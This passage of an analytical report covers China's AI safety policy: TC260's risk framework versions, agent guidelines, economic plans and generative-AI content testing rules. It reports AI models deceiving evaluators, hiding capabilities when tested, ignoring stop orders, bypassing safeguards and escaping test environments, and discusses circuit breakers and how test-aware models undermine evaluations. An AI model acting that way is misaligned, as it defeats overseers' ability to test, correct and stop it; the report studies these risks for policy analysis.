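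TC260 proposed only two technical measures against ethical risks in that version. Developers should filter data and check outputs to prevent discrimination, and AI systems in key sectors such as government and critical infrastructure should have efficient emergency controls. The controls would help if a system in a power station started to go wrong. Neither measure deals with a model that has copied itself to another computer, a danger that the document named but made hardly anyone responsible for preventing.

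Version 2.0 made the scenario more specific by describing a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in AI's intelligence, after which it might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The drafters also added a fifth principle, on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control. An expert commentary on the CAC's website linked this principle to threats to human survival and the possibility of AI "breaking loose".

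Version 2.0 also included technical countermeasures, such as circuit breakers, which cut a system off, and "one-click control" for extreme situations. An appendix on trustworthy AI opened by requiring a human control system at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. Sheehan and Singer report that Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important changes. According to China Daily (2025), Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory saw a "major leap" in the logic of governance, from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

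A circuit breaker helps only if people notice in time that they need it and the system does not interfere. Version 3.0 gives reasons to doubt both. TC260 now lists behaviour that departs from expectations among the inherent risks of models, alongside invented answers and weak safeguards. To finish a task, a model may break rules, take permissions and resources it was not given, bypass safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide its capabilities or refuse instructions.

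A box beside this entry cites industry reports of such behaviour. Some models kept working after users told them to stop. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Some broke out of their test environment and into real outside systems to get a better score.

The document does not name a model or a company. The Straits Times mentions two broadly similar cases from the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents escaped and carried out an intrusion, which the model-sharing platform Hugging Face investigated. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Because one of the cases involved a Chinese model, Beijing cannot easily treat the problem as a fault of American labs.

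In 2024 loss of control counted as something AI might one day do to society, so no particular company had to look for it. By 2026 its early signs were treated as a defect of models, which developers can test for before release. The larger scenario, in which AI escapes human control altogether, is still classed as a derivative risk.

The behaviour described in the box also creates a problem for the rest of the framework. The framework acknowledges that such behaviour makes AI systems harder to control and interrupt, and safety evaluations harder to trust. If a model behaves better in a test than in use, testers will give it too low a risk grade, and the countermeasures matched to that grade will be too weak. Third-party checks and spot checks work well against a company that embellishes its results, but less well against a model that recognises a test, because the model can mislead an honest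 inspector too.

The framework's preface also discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then does the same. It describes this as a trend that has already appeared. AI is beginning to accelerate its own progress, it says, and people need to watch whether the speed and direction of that progress will exceed what humans can foresee and control. This is a striking statement for a standards committee under the CAC's guidance to publish, and it goes well beyond the 2024 scenario. The proposed response is much milder than the warning. The preface asks for "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕), and the sentence on governance calls for studying common rules on catastrophic risks. Neither passage specifies when a lab should stop if it suspects its models are improving too fast.

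The fifth principle now singles out agents whose behaviour gets out of control. Its last sentence, on laws, technical monitoring, early warning, emergency response and constant human control, repeats Xi's Shanghai speech, as quoted by Xinhua, almost word for word. This probably helps the officials and engineers who work on loss of control, because they can now cite the president for a concern that in 2024 was backed only by the last line of a technical list.

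### Export controls and human survival on one list

The framework counts foreign export controls as a risk to AI safety. In version 1.0, TC260 warned that certain countries "may use" technology barriers and export restrictions to maliciously disrupt the global supply chain, which could cut off chips, software and tools. In version 3.0, TC260 drops the "may" and states that certain countries are using technological monopolies and export controls to block the supply chain. It also adds services to what China could lose.

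Both versions place this among the inherent risks, which are supposed to come from flaws in the technology itself, but a US Commerce Department decision is not a flaw in a Chinese model. The entry would be easier to defend as a matter of cybersecurity, TC260's original field, where keeping a system available is part of keeping it secure. A hospital whose AI system can no longer get software updates has a safety problem, whatever the reason. But the entry covers much more than that, including labs that cannot buy enough chips to train a larger model. Such a lab has lost an opportunity, but no patient or customer is less safe as a result.

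The breadth of *anquan* matters in practice here because the countermeasures are partly industrial policy. Under supply-chain security, version 1.0 called for more varied suppliers, joint development of AI chips, frameworks and software, and the open-source release of AI technologies. A company that switched to Chinese chips could report this as a safety measure, even if its models behaved exactly as before. Version 1.0 also told Chinese developers that supply models and algorithms abroad to comply with export control requirements, so its objection is to other countries' controls rather than to export controls in general.

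Open-source release makes China less dependent on foreign suppliers, but it also makes models harder to control. Version 3.0 describes the drawbacks of both open and closed models quite fairly. The developer of a closed model designs its safeguards alone, under rules that outsiders cannot easily audit and users cannot adjust. The developer of an open model loses control of its safeguards and cannot repair every copy at once. According to the television interviewer who spoke to Wen, version 3.0 also prohibits certain acts in the download and use of open-source models. Such a prohibition gives law-abiding companies a clear limit, but a voluntary framework is unlikely to deter someone who downloads a model in order to misuse it.

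The first principle shows how wide the idea of safety has become. Version 1.0 called for timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and the rights of individuals, in that order. Version 3.0 lists the rights of the public, the public interest, national security and, as a new item, human survival and development. The new order probably runs from the smallest scale to the largest and doesn't rank ordinary people above the state, since human survival comes last and can hardly be the least important item.

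One clause covers all four, so a faulty medical chatbot, a leak of state data and a runaway AI fall under the same instruction to take timely measures. In the commentary that China Daily describes, Wang similarly said the framework should guard national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Because human survival is already on the list, an official who worries about it does not need to prove that it belongs in Chinese policy. But the list does not rank the risks, and work on each one draws on the same inspectors and research money.

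Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in version 2.0. They infer how the Party ranks them from China's binding rules, where the main motive has been to control politically sensitive content, and privacy, discrimination and jobs have mattered less. They do not expect this to change, but they see the attention to weapons, open models and loss of control as an attempt to prepare early for larger dangers.

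AI that escaped human control would also escape the Party's control, so on this danger the Party's interest largely coincides with everyone else's. Their interests can differ when a model does exactly what its user wants. An open model without safeguards may follow its user's instructions perfectly, yet TC260 still lists the removal of those safeguards as a risk. Some of its reasons, such as the help these models could give hackers, would persuade most safety researchers. Others depend on Chinese law, since TC260 also worries about models that output "illegal information".

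### Who has the final say over an agent

In May 2026, four months before version 3.0, the CAC and other government bodies issued joint guidelines on AI agents. According to The Straits Times, developers should improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent. The guidelines list data poisoning, algorithm manipulation, system vulnerabilities and "operational loss of control" as security risks. Users should keep final authority over an agent's autonomous decisions.

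An agent that pays a company's invoices can illustrate the four abilities. Suppose someone slips a false bill into its files and the agent starts to pay a stranger. The company first has to discover this, for instance through a monitor that flags payments to new accounts. An employee then intervenes by pausing the agent, and blocks further payments by withdrawing its bank access. Finally, the company recovers by reversing the transfers and removing the false bill from the agent's memory.

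Recovery is the weakest of these steps because some actions can't be undone. A bank may reverse a transfer, but nobody can recall a trade secret that an agent has sent to a competitor. For irreversible actions, a developer has to limit the agent's permissions beforehand, because even good detection comes too late.

The rule that users have the final say is also hard to apply, because people use agents to save themselves work. An agent that asks for approval at every step saves little, and users will soon approve its requests without reading them. If it asks only about important decisions, someone has to define which decisions are important, and the agent has to recognise them. A user's final say therefore depends heavily on choices the developer makes earlier.

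The rule settles which humans should have control, a question the Initiative left open. Version 2.0 of the framework reserved the final decision for "humans" in general, while this rule gives it to the user. That protects the user from an overconfident assistant. But the guidelines still need the developer to block improper actions, including some that the user would approve, because user control does not protect other people from the user.

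In version 3.0, TC260 divides the risks of agents into four groups. The first concerns identity and permissions. An agent may have more access than its task requires, or an attacker may steal its credentials or impersonate it. The second concerns reasoning and planning, where an agent misunderstands what the user wants, drifts from the task or adopts a goal planted by an attacker. The third concerns the tools and services an agent calls on, which may be faulty or hostile. The fourth concerns memory. An agent may store false information and act on it weeks later, when nobody remembers where it came from.

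Most of these are familiar computer security problems in a new setting, and a company can work on them with familiar methods, such as narrow permissions and careful checks on outside software. Planning errors are different because they can happen without an attacker, and an agent may produce a result the user never wanted even though every step was within its permissions.

The framework's cybersecurity section describes the most serious version of this risk, in which an agent with a legitimate task may break the rules, form the intention to attack another system and carry out the attack by itself. In severe cases, it says, large incidents would follow without warning. A second box reports that advanced models in research and tests have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks, broken through the limits of the test and connected to outside networks. It attributes this to weak constraints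 on the models' behaviour, weak isolation and weak real-time monitoring, which allow faulty reasoning to turn into real operations.

A user's final say offers little protection in such a case, because the agent never asks for approval. The three weaknesses in the box suggest a need for controls that work without the agent's cooperation. Isolation is probably the most important, because it keeps the agent from reaching and attacking outside networks, whatever it concludes about its task.

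Robots and other AI systems with bodies have their own heading in 3.0, with risks that range from blinded sensors and injured workers to emotional dependence on a care robot. The framework also covers groups of machines, in warehouses or on the roads, where one machine out of control could set off a chain of accidents. Wen explains the new headings by saying that people in the internet age moved their activities from the real world into a virtual one, while agents and robots now carry actions from the virtual world back into the real one.

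Version 3.0 also has an appendix on agents, the "Agentic AI risk management framework", which takes up nine of the Chinese text's roughly forty-eight pages. The appendices on grading and on trustworthy AI take up about five pages together. Judging by page counts, which are a crude measure, the drafters put more effort into agents in 2026 than into those two subjects. A company that deploys an agent now has a separate scheme for managing the agent's risks, in addition to the general guidelines on development, deployment, operation and use.

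### How voluntary texts become rules

None of this is law, although Reuters writes that the May 2026 guidelines "require" developers to do certain things. Wen calls version 3.0 a benchmark, which regulators may use when they inspect a company's products, and adds that companies that follow it will find it easier to win users' trust. In China, the possible use in inspections is probably the stronger reason to follow it, because companies deal with the CAC repeatedly and would rather not have to explain why they ignored a text prepared under its guidance.

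Standards offer a more formal route. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework with the AI risk management framework of America's standards institute, NIST, which is also voluntary, but they expect China to turn its version into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan for standards to put the framework into practice. Standards for labelling AI-generated content had taken effect by October 2025. Ten days after the release of version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks. The drafters also want regulators in each sector to adapt the grades to their field, so banks and hospitals might eventually face different rules based on the same scale.

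Labelling was an easy place to start because it serves content control, which the Party already cared about most, and because an inspector can see at once whether a label is there. A standard for a circuit breaker is much harder to write. Engineers would have to agree on when it should trip and how to test it with a model that may behave differently during the test.

The rules on outside inspection are still fairly weak. Chinese standards allow developers to commission third-party safety assessments and envisage outside bodies and security researchers testing and auditing open models, The Straits Times reports. China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, a measure that the American company Anthropic has advocated.

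## Safety in China's economic plans for AI

Officials who read TC260's voluntary framework also have economic plans to carry out. These plans set numerical targets for output and adoption, so a ministry or province can tell whether it is falling behind. The plans also mention safety, but they rarely set numerical targets for it.

### The 2017 plan and its formula

In July 2017 the State Council published the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It set targets for the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030. China may have reached the 2030 target early. The *People's Daily* column on the horse comparison puts the core industries of the "intelligent economy" above 1 trillion yuan already, though that category may be wider than the plan's.

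The plan's first chapter warns that AI could disrupt jobs, law, privacy and international relations. It then tells officials to reduce the risks as far as possible and to ensure the "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控) development of AI. Xi used the same three words in Shanghai nine years later, but applied them to AI itself rather than to its development. The later wording sets a higher standard, because an industry can develop in an orderly way while many of its products remain unreliable.

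Safety supervision comes fourth among the plan's six supporting measures, after laws and ethics, policies to promote the industry, and technical standards. But the plan set a 2025 deadline for China to have a first set of AI laws and ethical norms and to be able to assess and control AI's safety risks.

China only partly met this deadline. The CAC had issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. But a comprehensive AI law dropped off the 2025 legislative agenda in favour of pilots, standards and narrower rules, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*. An expert at the CAC's technology centre acknowledged in September 2026 that testing was also behind.

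A national expert committee also issued *新一代人工智能伦理规范* (2021), a set of ethical norms, without penalties, meant to put the plan into practice. Under the fourth of its six basic requirements, "controllable and trustworthy", people may stop an AI system at any time, and AI must always remain under human control. China's diplomats took up this demand two years later, so it reached them partly through the follow-up to an industrial plan.

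### AI Plus

The AI Plus Initiative, which the State Council launched in August 2025, is mainly about spreading AI through the rest of the economy. It has "six key actions and eight foundational supports", according to Science and Technology Daily's *Establishing a Multi-Party Co-Governance Pattern to Promote the Safe and Orderly Development* (2025). The six actions cover science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and global cooperation. The supports include models, data, computing power and skilled people.

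The State Council wants new smart devices and AI agents to reach an adoption rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. It did not say what the percentage is a share of, which leaves ministries some freedom in reporting success, but the target still matters to them. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer cited in China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, calls the May 2026 guidelines on agents a supporting document for AI Plus, issued in the middle year of the push towards 70 per cent. The guidelines, which give users the final say over an agent, also list 19 kinds of use, from factories to tourism. In Wang's reading, they give governments, state-owned enterprises and large platforms the rules they need to start pilots and roll agents out.

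Safety is the last of the eight supports and has one paragraph. In it, the State Council calls for safer models, data, infrastructure and applications, and for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The paragraph mentions opaque models, invented answers and algorithmic discrimination, but not loss of control. The seventh support promises work on AI legislation and a better system of safety assessment and registration, in the same paragraph as public money and patient capital for AI companies. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, coordinates the programme, so it is responsible for both speeding up adoption and overseeing the safety work.

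*Anquan* also appears in AI Plus as something AI can provide. According to Cowhig's (2026) summary in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, the action on government includes public safety, disaster response and law enforcement. A city that buys an AI system for its police could count the purchase as progress on both adoption and security, even if nobody has tested the system's reliability.

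### The Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030

The Communist Party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, published in October 2025, mention AI safety in two places. After a passage on using AI in every industry, one sentence calls for stronger governance of AI through laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical guidelines. Xi repeated this list in Shanghai. Much later, the part on national security includes AI among the "emerging fields" in which the state should build up its capabilities, together with data, nuclear technology, space and the deep sea.

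A month later, Wu Dong, chief engineer of the CAC, said that China would continue to prioritise AI development during the plan period (Li, 2025, *Governance, tech key to healthy AI*). The CAC is the main AI regulator, so development is an official priority even there.

The best-known growth figure covers more than AI. The NDRC expects the "emerging pillar industries", which include chips, aerospace, biomedicine and intelligent robots, to produce more than 10 trillion yuan a year by 2030. They produced nearly 6 trillion in 2025, according to China National Radio's *“十五五”培育壮大新动能 政策发力点进一步明晰* (2026). Growth to 10 trillion would be an increase of about two-thirds, though officials call it a doubling.

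In July 2026, NDRC spokesman Jiang Yi said unnamed institutions expected 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in China's computing network over the five years, according to *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*, an article in the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報. The figure is a forecast rather than a budget, and Jiang warned against everyone rushing in at once. No official has published a comparable forecast for safety testing.

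The most concrete safety duties come from the industry ministry. At a briefing in August 2026, Vice-Minister Xin Guobin promised to monitor AI safety risks, share information about them and run a database of vulnerabilities in AI products, according to Xinhua's *强基础、拓应用，人工智能如何打开发展新空间* (2026). Xin also promised research on detecting synthetic media, protecting models and aligning them with human values. With such a database, if one factory finds that an attacker can fool its inspection model, other factories using the same model can learn of the flaw before someone exploits it there.

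But the ministry announced no deadline or budget for the database. At the same briefing, it set a target of about 100 model industrial parks and 1,000 model companies in emerging industries by 2035, according to China Central Television's *筑牢技术底座* (2026).

| Document | Growth target | Place of safety | Agency, deadline or money for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 plan | Core AI industry above 1 trillion yuan by 2030 | Fourth of six supporting measures | Deadline of 2025 for the ability to assess and control risks |
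| AI Plus, 2025 | Adoption above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 | Last of eight supports, one paragraph | NDRC coordinates the programme; no deadline or sum |
| 15th Five-Year Plan | Emerging industries above 10 trillion yuan by 2030, only partly AI | One sentence on governance and an entry in a list of security fields, in the Party's recommendations | Industry ministry has announced a vulnerability database; no deadline or sum |

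The NDRC's other texts follow the same order. Jiang's list of next steps in July began with innovation, applications and the business environment, and ended with the AI law, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). Safety is the seventh of eight actions in the *人工智能合作发展行动计划* (2026), the NDRC's plan for international cooperation on AI.

Chinese plans on any subject usually put safeguards near the end, so their position shows little about how much priority safety has. The lack of dates and funding amounts for safety is better evidence that it has low priority. Officials will have to account for missing the adoption target, but they may not have to account for neglecting risk monitoring until something goes wrong. State funds reportedly support some safety research, but none of these plans sets an amount for it.

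### What the planners announced in November 2026

On 3 November the NDRC gave its fullest account so far of what it will do about AI safety during the plan period. It did so at a briefing on new sources of growth, although the same series includes one on the country's "security base". Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, listed four areas of work, which Zhou (2026) reports almost in full in *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？*.

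The first is legislation. Wang said that China would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law and on laws covering data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Safety standards and ethical rules would apply to AI systems from development to withdrawal. Because the technology changes quickly, officials would review the rules regularly and change those that no longer fit.

Some of the standards are already under way. TC260's working group on AI safety met in Shanghai in May with more than 350 representatives of over 200 organisations and discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). China Briefing notes that regulators often use such standards to judge whether a company has obeyed binding laws. Companies may therefore have to follow the standards long before the legislature passes an AI law.

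Wang's second area was reducing the burden on companies. The NDRC wants transition periods for new rules, clear enforcement standards and services that help companies comply at lower cost. It will support regulatory sandboxes in different industries, with entry and exit procedures and plans for containing damage. In the third area, responsibility, Wang said that government departments should recognise the results of each other's inspections, and that developers and operators should disclose safety risks promptly and report incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative.

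Incident reporting could improve safety more than any other measure on Wang's list, because regulators cannot learn from failures they never hear about. Companies also have more reason to avoid this duty than any other, since reporting exposes them to inspections and bad publicity. Wang did not say whether the coming laws would punish companies that fail to report incidents or protect those that do. He also gave no date or funding figure for any of the safety measures.

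The last area was AI's effect on society. Wang promised action against deepfakes, discrimination, leaks of private data and emotional dependence on chatbots. He also promised to monitor the risk of job losses and to adapt social insurance to new kinds of work.

The promise on jobs has more policy support than the others. On 23 October the General Office of the State Council had made public guidelines on AI and employment, with 18 tasks in six areas, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* (Zhang and Fan, 2026) reports that AI projects with a large impact should undergo a job-risk assessment, and that employers should warn affected workers early and help them find other work.

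The guidelines also allow officials to slow the adoption of AI. In labour-intensive industries, officials should carefully manage how widely, how fast and how intensively companies introduce it, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). AI should go first to industries that lack workers or have dangerous working conditions. The NDRC has similar priorities for AI Plus, including mining, work at heights and disaster relief, according to Yicai's *国家发改委：健全“人工智能+”政策体系* (2026). Using AI in mines can serve both growth and safety, because machines replace people who might be killed. This safety benefit is for the miners, however, and the machines still have to be reliable.

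The guidelines are in tension with the adoption target, so a mayor whose city depends on clothing factories now has reasons both to adopt AI quickly and to wait. The clearest permission to slow AI in these economic documents protects jobs, not human control over AI. The documents contain a procedure for job losses but only a warning about loss of control, probably because officials can see unemployment in their own statistics and mass unemployment threatens social stability.

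### Rules, trust, adoption, growth

Officials argue that safety serves growth, so a plan for growth already contains a reason to pursue safety. This is their answer to the complaint that safety comes last in these plans. In *以安全治理护航人工智能产业创新*, an *Economic Daily* commentary of 25 September, Liu and Zhang (2026) argue that if security fails, the damage will spread beyond one company and may undermine the trust that the whole industrial chain depends on. Xinhua's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系述评之二* (2026), a commentary on Xi's Shanghai speech, denies that making AI trustworthy means shackling it.

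Together with the *Qiushi* commentary on clear rules and confident users, this forms an argument that rules create trust, trust brings adoption, and adoption brings growth, though each step can fail.

Rules create trust only if people know about them and expect someone to enforce them. Liu and Zhang themselves complain that some Chinese companies care more about an impressive demonstration than about reliability in daily use, and ignore risks in their supply chains. These companies already operate under Chinese rules. Good rules may reduce trust at first, because if companies start to report incidents as the NDRC wants, the public will hear about many more failures, including some that used to stay secret.

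The evidence on adoption is stronger but hard to interpret. Chinese authorities have issued about 20 AI regulations since June 2025, and the number of generative AI users passed 700 million in June 2026, 98 million more than six months earlier, according to China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026), which cites a report by the China Internet Network Information Center. These figures count against the idea that regulation has stifled consumer AI in China, but they do not show that regulation attracted the users, who also had better models and a government campaign to encourage them. About 76 per cent of internet users turn to AI mainly for answers to questions, which requires little trust because a wrong answer usually does them little harm.

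Trust should matter more to a factory, where a mistake can stop production. More than 30 per cent of China's larger manufacturers now use AI, but most still don't. Xie and Zhang (2025), in *促进制造业升级的人工智能治理*, offer a theoretical model of how decisions about using AI might work. In their model, a more capable AI makes a platform's data easier to share and use, but also less secure. Beyond a certain point the loss of security outweighs the gain, so there is a best range of capability. That range depends partly on how much the platform trusts AI and dislikes risk. This supports the view that trust affects how much AI an industry will use, but Xie and Zhang derive the result mathematically and do not measure whether safety rules raise trust in real factories.

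The state can also bring about adoption without trust. Managers at a state-owned company who have an AI target to meet may install agents that their staff consider unreliable. This would still count towards the 70 per cent target in AI Plus, although in the official argument trust comes before adoption.

Adoption need not bring growth either. Jiang said in July that China's AI-related industries were growing by more than 30 per cent a year. That figure measures the industries' output rather than the benefit to their customers. A company that buys an AI assistant nobody uses adds to that output but loses money. The 4 trillion yuan of investment in computing will also count as growth while the data centres are being built, whether or not anyone later finds a good use for them.

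### What compliance costs

The official argument conflicts with the simpler view that rules cost money and slow companies down. The NDRC partly accepts that view. It would be unlikely to promise cheaper compliance, transition periods and mutual recognition of inspections unless companies found the present system expensive. These costs probably weigh most on small companies, because a safety assessment costs about the same for a product with a thousand customers as for one with a million. None of the officials estimates the size of these costs.

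第一财经's *科学释义AI安全，守护AI生态健康发展* (2026), an editorial published in a Chinese business newspaper two days before Liu and Zhang's commentary, warns that the wrong safety policy could hold AI back. It distinguishes the fear that AI will escape control from the worry that personal agents will disrupt everyday life. It compares the fear of losing control to early fears of steam engines and cars, and argues that China should keep developing AI and guide it rather than slow down. The disruption from personal agents, it argues, needs law, above all clear rules on data rights and on liability when an agent causes harm.

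The editorial is right that a dispute over data needs different rules from a runaway system. Its comparison with cars is weaker. People came to accept cars partly because cars had brakes and drivers needed licences, not only because they got used to them. Fear of AI was also no longer just fear of the unknown, because nine days earlier TC260 had published reports of models that broke out of their test environments.

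Liu and Zhang want to limit the costs by making the rules stricter for some sectors than for others. Companies that supply government, finance or public security would face strict registration, safety tests and product recalls, while entertainment would rely more on self-regulation. *合力共筑人工智能安全屏障*, an *Economic Daily* column under the house pen name Jin Guanping, applies the same idea to regulatory sandboxes, with stricter entry for risky uses and looser conditions for mature technology. It reports good results from local sandboxes but gives no figures.

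Liu and Zhang's remark about the industrial chain also suggests a better argument than the claim that safety is profitable. If buyers can't tell careful companies from careless ones, one company's accident will drive customers away from all of them. The careless company bears only part of that loss, so it will spend too little on safety, and its competitors have little reason to spend more. Binding rules and inspections for every company can then leave the whole industry better off, even though each company would rather avoid the cost of complying.

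The argument that safety earns customers' trust gives planners no reason to spend anything on controlling a powerful model that a lab uses only for its own research, because there are no customers to lose.

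## Content rules for generative AI and social stability

In China, a company must satisfy the regulator before it releases a chatbot to the public, and most of what it must show concerns what the chatbot writes. The binding rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI, which the CAC and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out the tests and has been in force since 1 November 2025.

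### The Interim Measures of 2023

Article 4 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, English text from AGORA) requires companies to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve values from prosperity to friendliness. The article gives more space to banned content. Generated content may not incite people to subvert the state, overturn the socialist system or break up the country. It may not endanger national security, harm the nation's image or undermine social stability. The article also bans terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". The ban on harming the nation's image is probably the loosest, since an accurate account of a food scandal could harm that image.

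The article's other requirements would be familiar in other countries. Companies must prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and protect other people's health, privacy and reputation. They must also take steps to make their services more transparent and their output more accurate.

Article 9 makes the company responsible, as the producer, for whatever its chatbot writes. If it discovers illegal content, it must stop and remove it, retrain the model and report the matter to the authorities. It must also act against users who break the law with the chatbot, report them and keep the records. These duties would help the police catch someone who writes fraudulent messages to pensioners, but also someone who drafts a leaflet against the Party.

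Several clauses protect innovation. The most important exempts companies and institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a lab can test a model in-house even if it breaks every content rule. The CAC also softened some duties. Its April 2023 draft required generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model can guarantee. The final text only requires "effective measures" to improve accuracy. Other clauses call for "tolerant and cautious" supervision, shared computing resources and public training data, but companies cannot enforce them. The clause that encourages new applications also favors content that is "positive, healthy, and uplifting".

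Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. These requirements depend on a service's possible influence on the public, not on how powerful its model is.

The CAC also keeps a register of generative AI services. According to its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 133 services completed this filing in September and October 2026, bringing the total to 1,245. Developers who build an app on a model already on file need only register the app with the local office, and 955 apps or functions had been registered this way by the end of October. A travel assistant built this way, for example, relies largely on checks that someone else's model has passed. It must display the model's name and the filing or registration number.

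The total was 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC therefore accepted almost 500 services in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 in all of 2025. The filing requirement has not closed the market to new services. But these totals count only accepted services, so they don't show how many companies failed, waited or gave up.

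Samm Sacks of the American think tank New America wrote in a November 2026 *Financial Times* column that the review mainly checks whether models obey China's content controls. Sacks also argued that Western commentators are wrong to think Chinese AI safety is only about content control. The standard gives some support to both points.

### Thirty-one risks

GB/T 45654-2025 developed from a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the earlier document as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) and the final standard as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" in the number means the standard is recommended rather than compulsory, but the drafters wrote it partly to support filing, so a company that wants to file has good reason to follow it. The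 drafters included a research institute of the police ministry, as well as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, whose own chatbots or models need to pass the tests.

The drafters' English title calls these "basic security requirements". CSET's translators preferred "safety" because they read the text as mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse. That fairly describes how chatbots go wrong, but it fits less well with the first risk listed, incitement to subvert state power.

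The list turns Article 4 into something a company can test. Its five groups follow the article's five clauses in the same order.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum number of test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false and harmful information | 400 (50 for each risk) |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 450 (50 for each risk) |
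| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright, disclosure of trade secrets | 100 (20 for each risk) |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to physical or mental health, privacy or reputation | 140 (20 for each risk) |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly wrong or useless answers in medicine, finance or counselling | 40 (20 for each risk) |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, but the whole bank must contain at least 2,000, so the company decides how to distribute the other 870. It should update the bank every month.

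The company also needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each risk in the first group and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. The other three groups have no minimum. The company should update the list every week, which makes more sense for political nicknames and coded slang than for insults about age or gender, because those insults change slowly.

The list has no entry for a model that deceives its testers, copies itself or resists being switched off. A general entry for other illegal content would probably cover some requests for weapons or malicious software. But the whole list concerns what a model writes, so it does not cover the actions of agents, which much of TC260's newer framework addresses.

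### One chatbot's way through the tests

A hypothetical start-up wants to release a text chatbot in Chinese and English. The results below are invented, but the thresholds come from CSET's translation.

The start-up first considers an overseas discussion forum as a source of training data. Before collecting anything, it must take a random sample and count the items that contain any of the 29 risks in the first four groups. It finds such risks in 62 of 1,000 posts, or 6.2 per cent. This exceeds the 5 per cent limit, so the start-up may not collect the forum at all. The standard counts a whole domain name as one source, so harmless posts, such as recipes, are excluded along with the political ones. A news archive with 31 such items in 1,000 is acceptable, but the start-up must sample it again after collection. The start-up must also combine foreign data "reasonably" with domestic data, a term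 the standard does not define.

The start-up then filters all its data, because even an acceptable source contains some bad material. Reviewers read at least 4,000 of the remaining items, and at least 96 per cent of these must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of all the data, and at least 98 per cent of that sample must pass. To use personal information, the start-up needs the consent of the people concerned or another legal basis.

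People also write or label examples that teach the model how to respond. They may not check their own labels, and a reviewer must approve every example used for safety training. During training, engineers must look for back doors, which are hidden triggers that could make the model misbehave.

Reviewers then ask the finished model at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and software assesses its answers to at least 1,000 more. In both cases, at least 90 per cent of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks. Finally, reviewers ask it at least 300 questions it should refuse and at least 300 it should answer. The start-up fails at first and retrains its model.

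| Check | Sample | Pass mark | First attempt | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At most 160 bad items | 120 | Same data |
| Training data, checked by software | 6 million of 60 million items | At most 120,000 bad items | 90,000 | Same data |
| Answers, read by people | 1,000 questions | At most 100 risky answers | 70 | 82 |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At most 100 risky answers | 85 | 94 |
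| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 285 refusals | 294 | 288 |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions | At most 15 refusals | **36** | 12 |

The limit of one risky answer in ten is stricter than it may sound, because the questions are meant to provoke risky answers. Ordinary users would see far fewer. The test also uses the model's raw output, before any filtering. This is a good feature of the standard, because a company can't pass by putting a strict filter on a model that often gives risky answers.

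The pass mark has a weakness, however, because it is an average. If the bank has 2,000 questions and only the required 20 on harm to physical or mental health, a random draw of 1,000 will contain about ten of them. A model that gives a dangerous answer to all ten loses one percentage point and can still pass.

The company also writes its own test questions and may train on them. The drafters give an example of good practice in which the company uses the question bank to improve the model and then tests it again. A model can learn the right responses to 2,000 known questions and still fail when one is reworded. Monthly updates to the questions help a little, and so would a regulator who tested the model with different ones.

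It is uncertain whether companies do all this carefully. CSET's editors doubt that the stricter measures can be enforced, because Chinese AI companies face "cutthroat competition" and replace their models quickly.

### The limit on refusing harmless questions

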